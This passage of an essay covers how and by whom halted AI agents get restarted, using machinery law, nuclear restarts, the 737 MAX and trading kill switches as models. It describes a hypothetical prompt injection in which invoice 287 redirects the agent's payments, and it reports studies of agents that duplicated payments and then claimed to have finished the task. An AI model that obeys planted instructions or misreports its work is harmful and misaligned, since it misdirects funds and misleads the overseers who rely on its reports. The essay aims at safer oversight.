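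Most halted agents will probably have ordinary faults, such as a misread date, and treating them as possible saboteurs probably wastes time. But the separation takes little effort once a company has set it up, and it means the inspector doesn't have to judge the agent's motives in each case.

### Halts whose cause nobody finds

ISO requires the instructions to call for an inspection "in order to detect the reason for actuation". The clause has no provision for an inspection that finds no reason. ISO 13849-1 instead requires the stop to last until conditions are safe for restarting. A press can meet that requirement even if nobody knows why it was stopped. For example, a worker might look between the tools, find nobody there and no damage, and restart the press, even though nobody ever finds out who bumped the button.

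A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence about an agent. Suppose that one halt in ten has a real cause, that the rest are false alarms, and that a search of the press finds 95% of real causes. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there is a real cause after all is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%.

If a search of an agent finds only half of the real causes, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

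These figures are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. The chance was 10% in both cases before the search, and searching the agent only about halved it. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what the agent can do.

An unexplained halt may have been correct, as it was on the Smiler, which is a reason to keep an agent off until the cause is known. But the cause may never be found. A model can give different outputs for the same input, so engineers may be unable to reproduce what happened. If a company always insisted on a cause, it would have to abandon some useful agents permanently, and its staff would learn to write down any cause that sounded plausible. Worse, they might hesitate to halt an agent if they expected it to stay off for weeks.

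Added protection can be enough, but only if it works whatever the cause was. Suppose the invoice agent paid a supplier twice and nobody can find out why. The company could add a filter that blocks duplicate payments, but the same fault might next cause a payment to the wrong account. The company could instead withdraw the agent's access to the bank and let it only draft payments for a clerk to check and send. The fault could still produce bad drafts, and the clerk might miss one, but the agent couldn't send money by itself.

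These protections don't make up for not knowing what the agent has already done. The company can reset the agent without knowing why it paid twice, but should first find out which payments the agent made and whether other copies are running. If the search failed because part of the log is missing, the company should find out why it is missing before resetting the agent. The missing part might record further payments, and whatever removed it may still have access.

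The entry for an unexplained halt should stay on file after the reset, marked as unexplained. A single halt at the end of a month may mean nothing. If the agent halts again at the end of the next month, investigators may be able to compare the two entries and find the cause they missed the first time.

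## The start command and the state it starts from

When someone starts a press after a reset, the tools start moving from where they stopped. An agent can start from where it stopped, from an earlier checkpoint or from scratch, so whoever starts it also has to choose a state. If they choose badly, the agent may pay the same bills twice or go straight back to doing what got it halted.

### What machinery law requires of a start

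Point 1.2.3 of the EU's machinery laws, *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires someone to operate a start control deliberately, even for a restart. The same rule covers any "significant change in the operating conditions", which could mean a switch from slow running to full speed.

The operator must be able to check from each control position that the danger zones are empty, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is inside. If neither is possible, the machine must first give a warning signal, and people must have time to leave or to prevent the start. The Regulation also lets a supervisor start an autonomous mobile machine remotely, but only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. This is probably the closest model for agents, and it suggests testing the monitor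 and the log again just before the start, as was done at the reset.

Both EU texts relax the rule in two cases, provided this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. In one, a person restarts the machine with some device other than the start control. On some small presses, for example, the operator puts in a part and closes a hinged cover, which starts the press. ISO's general standard on machine safety, ISO 12100, permits such a cover only if the working cycle is short, nobody can remain in the danger zone with the cover closed, and a fault in the cover's switch can't start the press. If the cover stays open for longer than a preset time, which may be as short as one cycle, someone must reset the press before closing the cover can start it.

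The other case is the exception for automatic mode, which allows a packing machine to wait for the next box and then run again by itself. The law doesn't list the stoppages that qualify, so the test is whether the restart could endanger someone.

### Halts that may end without a human command

The same test works for AI systems if "hazardous" includes financial loss and harm to data or other people's computers. A halt caused by a rate limit passes easily, because nothing is left half finished and nobody decided that the agent should stop. An outside service has received too many requests, so it rejects the next one and returns a wait time. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, treats the rejected request as never executed, so the right recovery is to wait and try again.

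Crashes are harder to judge because they can interrupt an agent between two changes. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, payments, mail and other tasks. The agents write short programs that can each make several changes. When a program fails partway, the agent gets an error message, rewrites the program and carries on.

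Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 such failures. In 145, the databases showed that some of the changes had already taken effect, and the outcome was clear in 143 of these. In 30 of the 143, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Twenty of these recoveries repeated something the agent had already done, four destroyed data, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

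The share for today's agents could be quite different. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and most of the models were old or small. Some of the new mistakes may have been unrelated to the failure. But the 20 repetitions are enough to show that an agent that can change things shouldn't get the exception just because a crash halted it.

The exception can't apply to a halt for an unauthorised action. Whatever led to the action is probably still in the agent's context or in the model, so the agent may do it again. Such a halt is also equivalent to an emergency stop, for which the law has no automatic exception.

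| Why the system stopped | May it restart by itself? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outside service's rate limit | Yes, after the wait | The service executed nothing |
| A crash while the agent was only reading | Yes | Repeating a search changes nothing |
| A crash between payments | Only if a repeated payment has no effect | Some payments may have gone through |
| The company's own alarm for too many payments | No | The stop brings the rate down without curing the fault |
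| An unauthorised action | No | The cause is probably still there |

Engineers might call both the first-row and fourth-row halts "rate limits", so a launcher should check who imposed the limit.

The time limit on the press cover would be worth copying for halts that do qualify for automatic restart. An agent could resume by itself after a ten-minute outage but need a person to restart it after a day-long one, because prices, staff and instructions may have changed by then. A limit on the number of automatic restarts would stop an agent that keeps crashing and restarting on the same invoice.

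### When a start command counts

All other halts need a human start command, and the system needs a way to recognise a valid one. It can accept a start command only if the latch is clear and someone issued the command after the reset.

Comparing times is a poor way to check the second condition, because the clocks on two servers can disagree and a message can sit in a network for a while. It is safer to number the resets. Suppose the latest reset was number 7 and someone then halts the agent again. Any start command that people issue before or during this halt carries the number 7. The next reset has the number 8, and from then on only commands with an 8 count. If the company also stores the agent's state ("stopped", "ready" or "running") next to the halt flag, the rule becomes:

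1. If any halt is still uncleared, discard the command.
2. If the command doesn't carry the number of the latest reset, discard it.
3. If the state is "ready", change it to "running" and start the agent. Otherwise, discard the command.

The database has to perform the check and the change in the third step as a single operation. Otherwise, two launchers can both read "ready" before either writes "running", and two copies of the agent will start. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested a similar race, in which several processes use the same human approval to resume a waiting agent at the same moment. In 36 of 40 test configurations, the approved action ran as many times as there were processes. When the competing processes were on separate machines, the action still ran twice in each of the ten repetitions. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage first, so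 that one goes ahead and the others are refused.

The rule doesn't interfere with recovery from ordinary crashes. A crash leaves the stored state at "running", so a supervisor that finds the process dead may restart it if the halt qualifies for the automatic exception. A commanded halt changes the state to "stopped", and the supervisor must then not restart the agent.

### Commands from before the halt

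A valid start command can still cause an AI system to carry out outdated instructions. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers has been halted for a week, and the finance team has paid 20 urgent bills by hand. The agent's queue still holds the instructions to pay those bills. If the agent works through the queue after the restart, it will pay them a second time, even though every instruction was correct when written.

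Work instructions therefore need to carry the same number as start commands. The harness can set aside every task with an old number, and a person can reissue those that still make sense. Sorting through them by hand would be tedious for a chat agent with thousands of waiting questions, but the company could drop that queue, since people who asked days earlier have probably found answers elsewhere.

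A program that gets no answer usually sends its message again, often with a new timestamp, which can make an old command look new. The second message should keep the first one's reset number because both come from the same decision. Retries also cause other errors. In Li's tests, when the software around the agent silently repeated failed requests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

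A scheduled wake-up is a similar case. An entry that starts the agent at two every night produces a command that is only seconds old, but someone may have written the entry months before the halt. If the scheduler could fetch the latest reset number, every command it sent would be treated as valid. The number should instead be stored in the schedule entry, so that the schedule stays inactive after a reset until someone confirms it.

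Some agent software already has rules of this kind for pauses. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the apps people use them in, lets an agent pause to ask for approval or information. An answer that arrives after the question expires produces an error. While questions are open, the agent must reject any new input that doesn't address them, and a single reply must address all of them, much as people have to release every pressed stop button. The agent asks for these pauses itself, whereas for an operator's halt, something outside the agent would have to enforce the same rules.

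### Continuing, replaying or starting afresh

Once the harness accepts a start command, it has to load a state. It can continue from the last checkpoint, which loses the least work. It can replay from an earlier checkpoint and have the agent redo the later steps. Or it can start over with an empty context and the original task, perhaps with a note from a person about what is already done.

Going back seems to work better than continuing for finishing difficult tasks. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 engineering assignments with several requirements each. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it always continued from its current state. It did better when it started over with notes on earlier attempts, and best when it could return to a checkpoint of its choice. Agents that continued got stuck first because they had to work with files they had already damaged.

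This shouldn't be taken as the answer for halted agents. Zhuang and colleagues measured completed tasks, and their agents chose for themselves when and how far to go back. After a commanded halt, a person should make that choice. The system also restores only the agent's context and working files, and can't undo requests to outside services.

Checkpoints vary widely in what they contain. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for building or running agents and found three main types. Some save the conversation and the progress of the task but not the files, some save mainly the files, and some save a whole virtual computer, including its memory. None of them saves the state of the outside world, so a bank account or mailbox the agent was using may have changed since the checkpoint.

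Restoring one part without the other can produce a combination that never existed. Suppose an agent removes malware from a program, scans the result and records that it is clean. If an operator then restores the old files but keeps the newer conversation, the malware is back, but the record of a clean scan remains. In tests of five systems, Wu and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs. In 67.2% of the runs, the checkpoint lacked some internal state that mattered to the task.

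The meaning of a restored context can also change. The same tests turned up 1,357 expressions that depend on when or where someone reads them, and "now" was the most frequent. An agent whose context includes a plan to pay everything due now will pay a different set of bills if the restart comes three weeks later. Writing the date into the plan would avoid this.

The way an operator stopped the agent may also matter. Khan tested LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and found that it repeated finished work after someone killed the process but not after a planned interruption. Another framework, CrewAI, repeated finished steps, contrary to its documentation. Someone who chooses a checkpoint therefore needs to test what the framework does with it.

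The choice of checkpoint also affects the inspection before the reset, because an inspection of the agent as it was at the halt doesn't cover a state saved two days earlier. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises a payment to one supplier. If it then returns to the checkpoint to look at another supplier, its context contains neither the approval nor the payment, but both still exist. In Zheng and colleagues' design, software checks a record that the agent can't alter to decide whether a restore is safe, and the decision lapses as soon as the record changes. A person's approval of a restart could work the same way, by naming the checkpoint and lapsing if anything relevant happens before the start.

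### An invented example: 500 invoices

Suppose a company gives its agent 500 invoices to pay in order, and someone halts it partway through. By then the bank has confirmed 312 payments, and the agent has sent nine more that are still unconfirmed. Its last checkpoint was saved when it had paid 300.

| Invoices | At the halt | According to the checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 300 | Paid and confirmed | Paid |
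| 301 to 312 | Paid and confirmed | Not yet paid |
| 313 to 321 | Sent, not confirmed | Not yet paid |
| 322 to 500 | Not sent | Not yet paid |

If the agent restarts from the checkpoint without protection, it will pay invoices 301 to 312 a second time. It will also resend the next nine payments, each of which is a duplicate if the first attempt went through. The restart will therefore repeat 12 to 21 payments.

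Saving a checkpoint around every payment would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a failure can still occur between making the payment and recording it, whichever the agent does first. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows with payments, messages and other outside actions, and forced a failure between the two steps. When the software acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, usually because it repeated the action. When the software recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because it skipped an action that had never happened.

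The usual remedy is a unique key for each payment, which programmers call an idempotency key. The harness derives it from the invoice number before the first attempt and sends it with the payment. If the bank has already carried out a payment with that key, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The agent can then repeat all 21 payments without harm. Li tested nine recent models in a simulation of six services. Offering a key on every action that changed something lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second.

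The company should also reconcile its records with the bank's before the restart. Suppose the bank's list shows 12 payments for invoices 301 to 312 and seven of the nine unconfirmed payments, bringing the total to 319 paid invoices. The bank has no record of the other two, so the company would naturally conclude that they never arrived.

But they may still be on their way. When only the confirmation had got lost, the best models in Li's tests checked first and made duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request itself was slow, the same models checked, found nothing, sent it again and made duplicates in 56% of runs. More careful checking wouldn't have helped, because a lost request and a slow one look identical until the slow one arrives. Anyone who always resends after some waiting time will therefore sometimes resend too early. Resending after a wait is safe only if the service guarantees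 a maximum delay. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes reconciliation as leaving the outcome open until the service provides evidence.

Keys are more useful after a short halt, and reconciliation after a long one. After an hour, the bank's list may be incomplete, but the keys still work. After a month, the slow requests have almost certainly settled, but the bank may have deleted the keys, since some payment services do so after as little as a day. A company that uses both can record 319 invoices as paid, resend two with their old keys and let the agent continue with the remaining 179.

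The agent also has to learn about the corrected record. Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, the manual for a set of tools for building AI applications, describes two options for a waiting tool call. A person can supply its result, in which case the tool doesn't run, or have the tool run again with its original input. The company would supply the result for the seven payments on the bank's list and run the tool again for the two missing ones.

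The agent's summary cannot replace the bank's list. In 90% of the runs in which Li's agents had duplicated something, they reported completing the task.

### Why a replay may take a different course

An ordinary program that restarts from a checkpoint usually sends the same request with the same key. A language model writes the request again, and the new version may be different. Developers can set a model to always pick the most likely next word, but small rounding differences in the processors can still change the output.

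Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that recognises repeated payments by their reference number, which the agent generated itself. In all ten trials with a restored checkpoint, the agent paid again under a new reference, and the bank accepted the payment as new. There were no duplicates in ten trials without a restore. On a larger scale, Wu and colleagues found that replays changed the outcome in a way that mattered to the task in 67.7% of their runs.

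Telling the model to reuse its keys doesn't seem to be enough. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a small pilot with 17 failures and one fairly small model. The harm didn't noticeably decrease, because the model gave the same operation a new key. Larger models may do better, but whether a model retries at all can depend on something as trivial as the order of its options. According to *RetryBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried less often in some tasks when "retry" was listed first.

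The harness could instead compute the key from the content of the request, such as the payee and the amount. Trofimov and Novikov found that such keys would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, but would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 of the episodes they examined. A supplier may well send two separate €400 bills in the same month, and a key made from payee and amount would block payment of the second. The invoice number is a better basis because it identifies the debt and stays the same however the model words the request or orders the payments.

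A key does not protect against a new mistake. If the agent had not yet paid a €400 invoice before the halt, and on the replay misreads it and pays €4,000, the bank treats this as a first payment because the key is new. The company needs a separate check to catch such mistakes, for example one that compares each amount with the purchase order.

### When the checkpoint contains the cause

Sometimes the agent's saved context includes what led to the halt. Suppose invoice 287 in the example contained a hidden instruction to send all further payments to a new account. The agent obeyed, and the company halted it at invoice 321. The checkpoint at invoice 300 includes the hidden instruction, so an agent that starts from there will keep sending money to the new account, even if someone has cleared the latch correctly and given a valid start command.

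If the company has another checkpoint from invoice 200, the agent can start from a clean context. But up to 121 payments could then be repeated instead of 21. Payment keys are therefore useful even to a company that saves checkpoints constantly, because they let it go back as far as it needs to. The keys would also block new payments to the suppliers whose money went to the wrong account, since the bank has already carried out a payment for those invoices. Someone has to try to recover that money and then issue new keys by hand.

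Going back doesn't help if the agent reads invoice 287 again. Somebody first has to take the invoice out of the pile and look for copies of the instruction in notes or memory files the agent keeps outside the checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues' system adds the agent's own summary of the failed attempt to the restored context. The summary helps an agent that has merely got stuck, but it could also bring back the false account number. A person should write the summary for a halted agent, or at least read it.

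Even an accurate note about the failure may make the agent more likely to repeat it. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Gumaan in which small models became more likely to repeat a failed call when they could see it along with its error message. It isn't clear whether large models do this too. It may be safer to tell the agent which invoices remain and leave out what went wrong.

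If the harmful goal was part of the original task, every checkpoint contains it, and only a fresh start with a corrected task will remove it. If the fault is in the model, such as a behavior learned in training, none of the three kinds of start will remove it, because they all load the same model. The company then has to change the model or restrict what the agent can do.

### Returning in stages

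Since nobody can be sure that the cause is gone, it makes sense to start with limited users, tools or permissions and widen them after a check. Software engineers do something similar with an algorithm called a circuit breaker, which sits between a program and a service it calls. It has three states, whose names come from electricity, where current flows through a closed circuit. The numbers below are typical settings that engineers can change.

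1. Closed: all calls go through, and the breaker counts the failures. After five failures within a minute, it opens.
2. Open: the breaker refuses every call immediately. After 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
3. Half-open: the breaker lets three trial calls through and refuses the rest. If all three succeed, it closes. If one fails, it opens again and another 30 seconds begin.

The pause gives an overloaded service time to recover, which it might not do if hundreds of agents kept calling it. For planned maintenance, Restate lets an operator manually pause all agents that use a database and resume them when the work is done.

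The circuit breaker departs from the machine rule when it goes from open to half-open. A timer clears the latch, and the next call that comes along serves as the start command. Nobody has looked at the service, and all that has changed is that 30 seconds have passed. The trial calls are also real ones. If the program is paying invoices, three suppliers receive money. (The breaker in a household fuse box follows the machine rule more closely, because it stays off until someone pushes the lever back.)

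The exception for automatic mode covers these automatic trials when an outside service is overloaded or down and a repeated call does no harm, but not after a halt for an unauthorised action. A company can still keep the three states if it replaces the timer with a reset and a start command, both given by a person. The half-open state then becomes the first stage of the return. The step back to open should stay automatic, because a needless stop does little harm.

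The step from half-open to closed also needs a person. Point 1.2.3 requires the same deliberate act for a "significant change in the operating conditions" as for a start, and a wider set of permissions seems a fair equivalent of such a change. The invoice agent might first only draft payments for a clerk to send, then pay known suppliers up to €500, and later pay everyone. Someone would have to approve each step after looking at the results of the one before.

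A few successful trials are much weaker evidence about an agent than about a service. A service that is down fails nearly every call, so three successes in a row are good evidence that it is back. An agent's fault may show up only once in 300 payments. The chance that such a fault doesn't appear in ten trial payments is (299/300)¹⁰, or about 97%. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would need about 900 payments, nearly two full batches.

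The clerk and the €500 limit are therefore meant to keep any damage small in the early stages, while the evidence builds up. The company can also learn more from each trial by choosing which cases the agent gets. If invoice 287 caused the halt, the agent should get a copy of it before the first stage, with a payment tool that records the request but sends no money.

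## Who may restart machines, reactors, aircraft and trading systems

ISO's emergency-stop standard requires a human to reset a stopped machine deliberately, but it doesn't specify which human, so an employer can leave the job to a shift leader or to whoever is nearest. Other safety rules do specify who has the authority to restart. Depending on what has stopped, it may be the worker who was inside the machine, a manager at the power station, a national regulator or the staff of an exchange.

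### The worker who fitted the lock

In American factories, the person who may restart a machine is usually the one it could injure. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, federal standard 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly. Each worker fits a personal lock before reaching in, and normally only that worker may remove it. The lock must also identify its user, according to *OSHA Control of Hazardous Energy Lockout/Tagout Standard*, a summary in the trade magazine ISHN. Workers know best whether their own hands are out of the machine and have a strong reason to be sure, whereas a supervisor who is behind schedule might be tempted to assume that everyone has finished.

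The standard sets out what must happen before the machine runs again. The Teamsters union's outline, *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)*, has the same elements.

1. The workers inspect the area, take away tools and other loose items, and check that the machine's parts are intact.
2. They check that everyone is out of the way.
3. Each worker removes their own lock.
4. Someone tells the people who operate the machine or work near it that the locks are off.

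No one may start the machine until the last lock is off. Removing that lock is therefore a reset, and starting the machine still takes a separate command. If the workers need power for a test during a repair, they may take the locks off temporarily, but they have to clear the area first and put the locks back afterwards.

When a crew works on a machine, one authorised employee takes responsibility for the group and must be able to find out who is still exposed. Each member still hangs a personal lock on a shared device when they begin work and removes it when they stop. The device is often a box containing the keys to the isolators, and it won't open until the last lock is removed. The crew leader can coordinate the job but can't decide for other members that they are safe. At a change of shift, the outgoing and incoming workers must hand over so that the machine is never without a lock.

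If a worker goes home with the key, the employer may have the lock removed, but only under a written procedure that it has trained people to use and can show to be as safe as having the worker remove it. Someone must verify that the worker isn't on the site and make all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows about the removal before they next start work there. Otherwise, they might reach into the machine believing their lock is still on it.

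A company could use much the same procedure for an AI agent if the engineer who halted it is on holiday. A colleague could clear the halt after trying to reach the engineer, who would need to know this before working on the agent's files again, or they might assume it was still idle. But unlike someone working on a machine, an engineer who halts an agent that pays invoices won't be injured if it restarts too soon, so there is less reason to trust that engineer's judgement alone.

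### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

The decision to restart a reactor depends heavily on records, because nobody can look inside a running reactor for a fault. In February 1983, staff at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey restarted a reactor without noticing evidence in the records that a safety system had failed.

A reactor trip is a rapid shutdown. When instruments detect a dangerous condition, the protection system sends a signal to two circuit breakers. Opening either one cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Failure to trip could damage the cooling system badly enough for the core to melt, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*. "ATWS" stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance during which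 the automatic shutdown fails.

The main events appear in NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983):

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 1982 | A trip breaker on Unit 2 fails in a test |
| 6 January 1983 | A breaker on Unit 2 fails during a real trip, and workers then clean and lubricate the trip mechanisms on Unit 1 too |
| 20 February | Both breakers work properly in real trips |
| 22 February | Both breakers on Unit 1 fail to open, and nobody notices |
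| 25 February | Both breakers on Unit 1 fail again |
| 26 February | After questions from NRC inspectors, the utility discovers the failure of 22 February |

On 22 February, the water level in Unit 1's steam generators fell quickly during a start-up, and the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before he could use it. The protection system had already sent its own signal, but both breakers had failed to open about three seconds before the manual trip, according to NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). The manual switch worked because it also operates a second mechanism in each breaker, which the automatic signal didn't use.

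From the control room, this looked like a successful shutdown. Dircks (1983) reported to the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Evaluation* that an alarm panel showed which condition had set off the trip signal, but the operators cleared the panel without noting the cause. A computer had also printed the order of events. The utility reviewed every trip, but it had no formal review procedure, and its reviewers didn't know the printout well enough to interpret the timing of its entries. So the staff restarted the reactor without a working automatic shutdown.

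Three days later, during another start-up, the water level again fell too low. Neither breaker opened, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, as a second *Licensee Event Report* (1983) records. They took about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed.

The breakers worked on 20 February, which shows that one successful trial proves little about an intermittent fault. The inspection after the first failure should also have covered more than the cause of the shutdown. The staff knew why they had tripped the reactor on 22 February, but they didn't know that the automatic trip had failed. They needed to compare how the equipment had behaved with how it should have behaved to find that out.

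### What Salem had to do before restarting

The chairman of the NRC (1983) told New Jersey's governor on 1 April that the utility had promised to keep Salem shut until the NRC was sure the repairs were sufficient. The NRC divided the remaining work into tasks required before the restart and tasks that could follow it.

Before the restart, the utility had to fit new trip mechanisms. The manufacturer tested each one 25 times, and the utility then tested it ten more times on the breaker. The utility also had to measure the force needed to trip each breaker, because one had needed 38 ounces, above the manufacturer's maximum of 31. All 56 licensed operators took a course of about three hours with a written exam. But when the NRC checked five exam papers, only one operator had correctly listed the seven steps for shutting down the reactor by hand. The utility then agreed to have each operator carry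 out the steps in a control room or simulator.

The utility could wait until after the restart to study how long the breakers would last. It had six months from start-up to decide how often to replace them, and was planning a long series of test trips to inform that decision.

The investigators found dirt, poor lubrication, wear and unusually frequent use. They concluded that excessive wear, made worse by poor maintenance, was the main problem, but they did not reduce the failure to a single cause. Dircks considered the cause "sufficiently identified for restart", given the new parts and the further tests. The NRC accepted some uncertainty about the old parts but wanted evidence that the new ones worked, which is a useful precedent for a halted AI system whose fault engineers can explain only in part.

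### The review after every reactor trip

In July 1983, the NRC applied the lesson to the whole industry with Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. The letter required utilities to have a programme ensuring that the causes of unscheduled shutdowns, and the response of the safety equipment, "are fully understood prior to plant restart". Utilities had 120 days to reply under oath.

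The part of the letter's enclosure that covers this review appears in Public Service Company of Colorado's *John F. Doherty; Petition for Rulemaking, Docket No. PRM-50-40* (1986). Each utility had to describe:

- its criteria for deciding that a restart is acceptable
- who reviews a shutdown, with what authority, qualifications and training
- where the reviewers get enough information to reconstruct the event
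- how they compare what happened with what should have happened
- when they need an independent assessment, and how they preserve physical evidence for it

The NRC didn't name the post that should hold restart authority, but Salem's utility had already chosen two, the Operations Manager and the General Manager. After two licensed supervisors have reviewed a trip, the Operations Manager may authorise a restart if the cause is clear and all the equipment worked as designed. If there is doubt about either, a committee reviews an investigation and the General Manager decides. The supervisors record their findings and the required repairs on a form and attach the printouts, and the utility keeps the report on file.

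NRC staff asked why the General Manager, who is responsible for the whole plant, didn't make every restart decision. The utility replied that he would always hear about the event and could overrule the Operations Manager. The staff accepted this but also had the utility bring in an instrument specialist to read the printout before each restart, because the supervisors had shown they might misread it.

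The NRC compiled the best features of the utilities' replies into guidelines. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, two people should lead the review. One should be a manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence for the plant, and the other a technical adviser or specially trained engineer. If either refuses to agree to a restart, the reactor should stay shut down until a committee has reviewed the trip, so an engineer with doubts can delay a restart that the manager wants.

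After more serious events, the company no longer decides whether to restart. Safety limits protect the barriers that contain a reactor's radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and record the cause and the corrective action. "Operation must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission," according to section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations on the eCFR, the US government's online code. For difficult restarts, an NRC manual allows a regional administrator to set up an oversight panel to advise on approval.

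In 1985, John F. Doherty petitioned the NRC for a stricter rule. A utility that couldn't determine the cause of a trip within eight hours would have to put the reactor into cold shutdown, which takes much longer to return from, while it kept investigating. At least one utility already had this policy. Doherty pointed out that Salem's rules had allowed senior managers to authorise a restart without knowing the cause.

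Public Service Company of Colorado opposed the petition. It argued that the generic letter had already solved the problem and left room for differences between reactors. It said its own procedure required the station manager, in deciding to restart, to determine that the cause was known and corrected. But the procedure it attached let the manager decide whether the analysis had been adequate even if nobody had positively identified the cause.

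Doherty was right about that gap, but his rule probably wouldn't have prevented the second failure at Salem. According to his own petition, the utility thought an operator had tripped the reactor manually on 22 February. It believed it had an explanation, so a deadline for finding one would have made no difference.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airline can keep its own aircraft on the ground whenever it likes, but once a regulator has grounded a type of aircraft, the airline needs the regulator's permission to fly it again. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes in less than five months had killed 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor caused an automatic flight-control function to push the nose down repeatedly. China and many other countries had grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

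The FAA rescinded its order on 18 November 2020, 20 months later. At the same time, it issued Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, a legally binding list of work. Before further flight, airlines had to do the following for each aircraft:

1. Install new software for the flight control computers.
2. Install new software for the cockpit displays.
3. Add new and revised pilot procedures to the flight manual.
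4. Change the routing of wires that control the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.
5. Test the sensors that had given the false readings.
6. Make a test flight without passengers.

The FAA had lifted the grounding for the whole fleet, but each aircraft stayed on the ground until every item on its own list was complete. Pilots also needed new training, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme.

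Boeing designed the new software, but the FAA made the final decision on whether it was safe. FAA engineers reviewed the design, and FAA pilots flew the aircraft in certification tests. Steve Dickson, the head of the agency, flew it in September 2020. An advisory board with experts from the US Air Force, NASA and elsewhere examined the FAA's work. Pilots and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe evaluated the training. The FAA had published a draft of the directive for public comment in August 2020.

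The FAA set no return date in advance, and Dickson repeatedly said that the review had no timetable. Boeing did make forecasts, and in December 2019 the FAA criticised the company's schedule as unrealistic. A fixed date would have put the reviewers under pressure to stop looking, and the wiring in the fourth item shows why that mattered. Engineers found during the review that some wires ran so close together that a short circuit might make the stabiliser move by itself. The problem was separate from the faulty sensor data and emerged around the end of 2019, when Boeing had hoped the aircraft would already be flying.

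Other regulators made their own decisions. The European Union's aviation agency did not release the aircraft until January 2021, so an American airline that wanted to fly one to Paris in December 2020 still needed a second permission. Its position was similar to that of a worker who cannot restart a machine until a colleague takes the last lock off the box.

### Trading firms that cut themselves off

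Twenty months is too long to keep a trading firm out of the market after a software fault, but such a fault can also ruin a firm quickly. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital deployed faulty software and lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Exchanges now offer kill switches that let a firm cut off its own trading.

A firm trading on Nasdaq's options market can use a kill switch by sending a message that cancels its existing orders and blocks new ones from the accounts it has named. Under the rule as Nasdaq adopted it (Options 3, Section 17 of its rulebook), the firm can't lift the block itself. It has to make a verbal request to the exchange, whose staff then set an indicator that permits re-entry. The system notifies the firm. It also notifies the clearing firm, which is financially responsible for the firm's trades, if the clearing firm has asked for such notices.

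The exchange's kill switch is similar to the machinery rule. The exchange's staff perform the reset, but the firm trades nothing until it sends a new order. The kill switch cancels the firm's old orders instead of suspending them, so none can execute when the block ends.

The requirement to call also prevents a program from reconnecting by itself. But the rule doesn't require the firm to explain what went wrong or show that it has fixed the fault, and the exchange's staff couldn't easily check the firm's software. A caller who wrongly believes the problem is over could therefore get the block lifted.

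Under New York Stock Exchange Rule 7.19, the exchange can automatically block a trading firm that breaches a risk limit. To let the firm trade again, the exchange needs the firm's consent, and also its clearing firm's consent if the trading firm has allowed the clearing firm to set the limits. The clearing firm may have to pay if the trading firm can't. Like the worker with a lock on the machine, it could suffer from a bad restart, so it has a good reason to ask questions.

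### Comparing the restart authorities

The table compares the rules on four points. For trading, it uses Nasdaq's kill switch.

| Case | Is the restarter the one who stopped it? | Does the restarter profit from running? | What evidence do the rules require? | Is there a record of the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked-out machine | Yes, each worker for their own lock | Not directly, though the employer does | The machine is intact and everyone is clear | The standard requires none for each removal |
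| Reactor after an ordinary trip | Usually not; an operator or the protection system stops it and a manager permits the restart | Yes, through the utility | The cause and the behaviour of safety equipment, or a further review | Yes, in a report on file |
| Reactor after exceeding a safety limit | No; the operator stops it and the NRC permits the restart | No | The cause and the corrective action | Yes |
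| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, the FAA | No | Design reviews, flight tests and work on each aircraft | Yes, in published orders |
| Trading firm | No; the firm stops and exchange staff readmit it | Yes, the exchange earns fees from trading | A verbal request | The system sends a notice, but the rule requires no written reasons |

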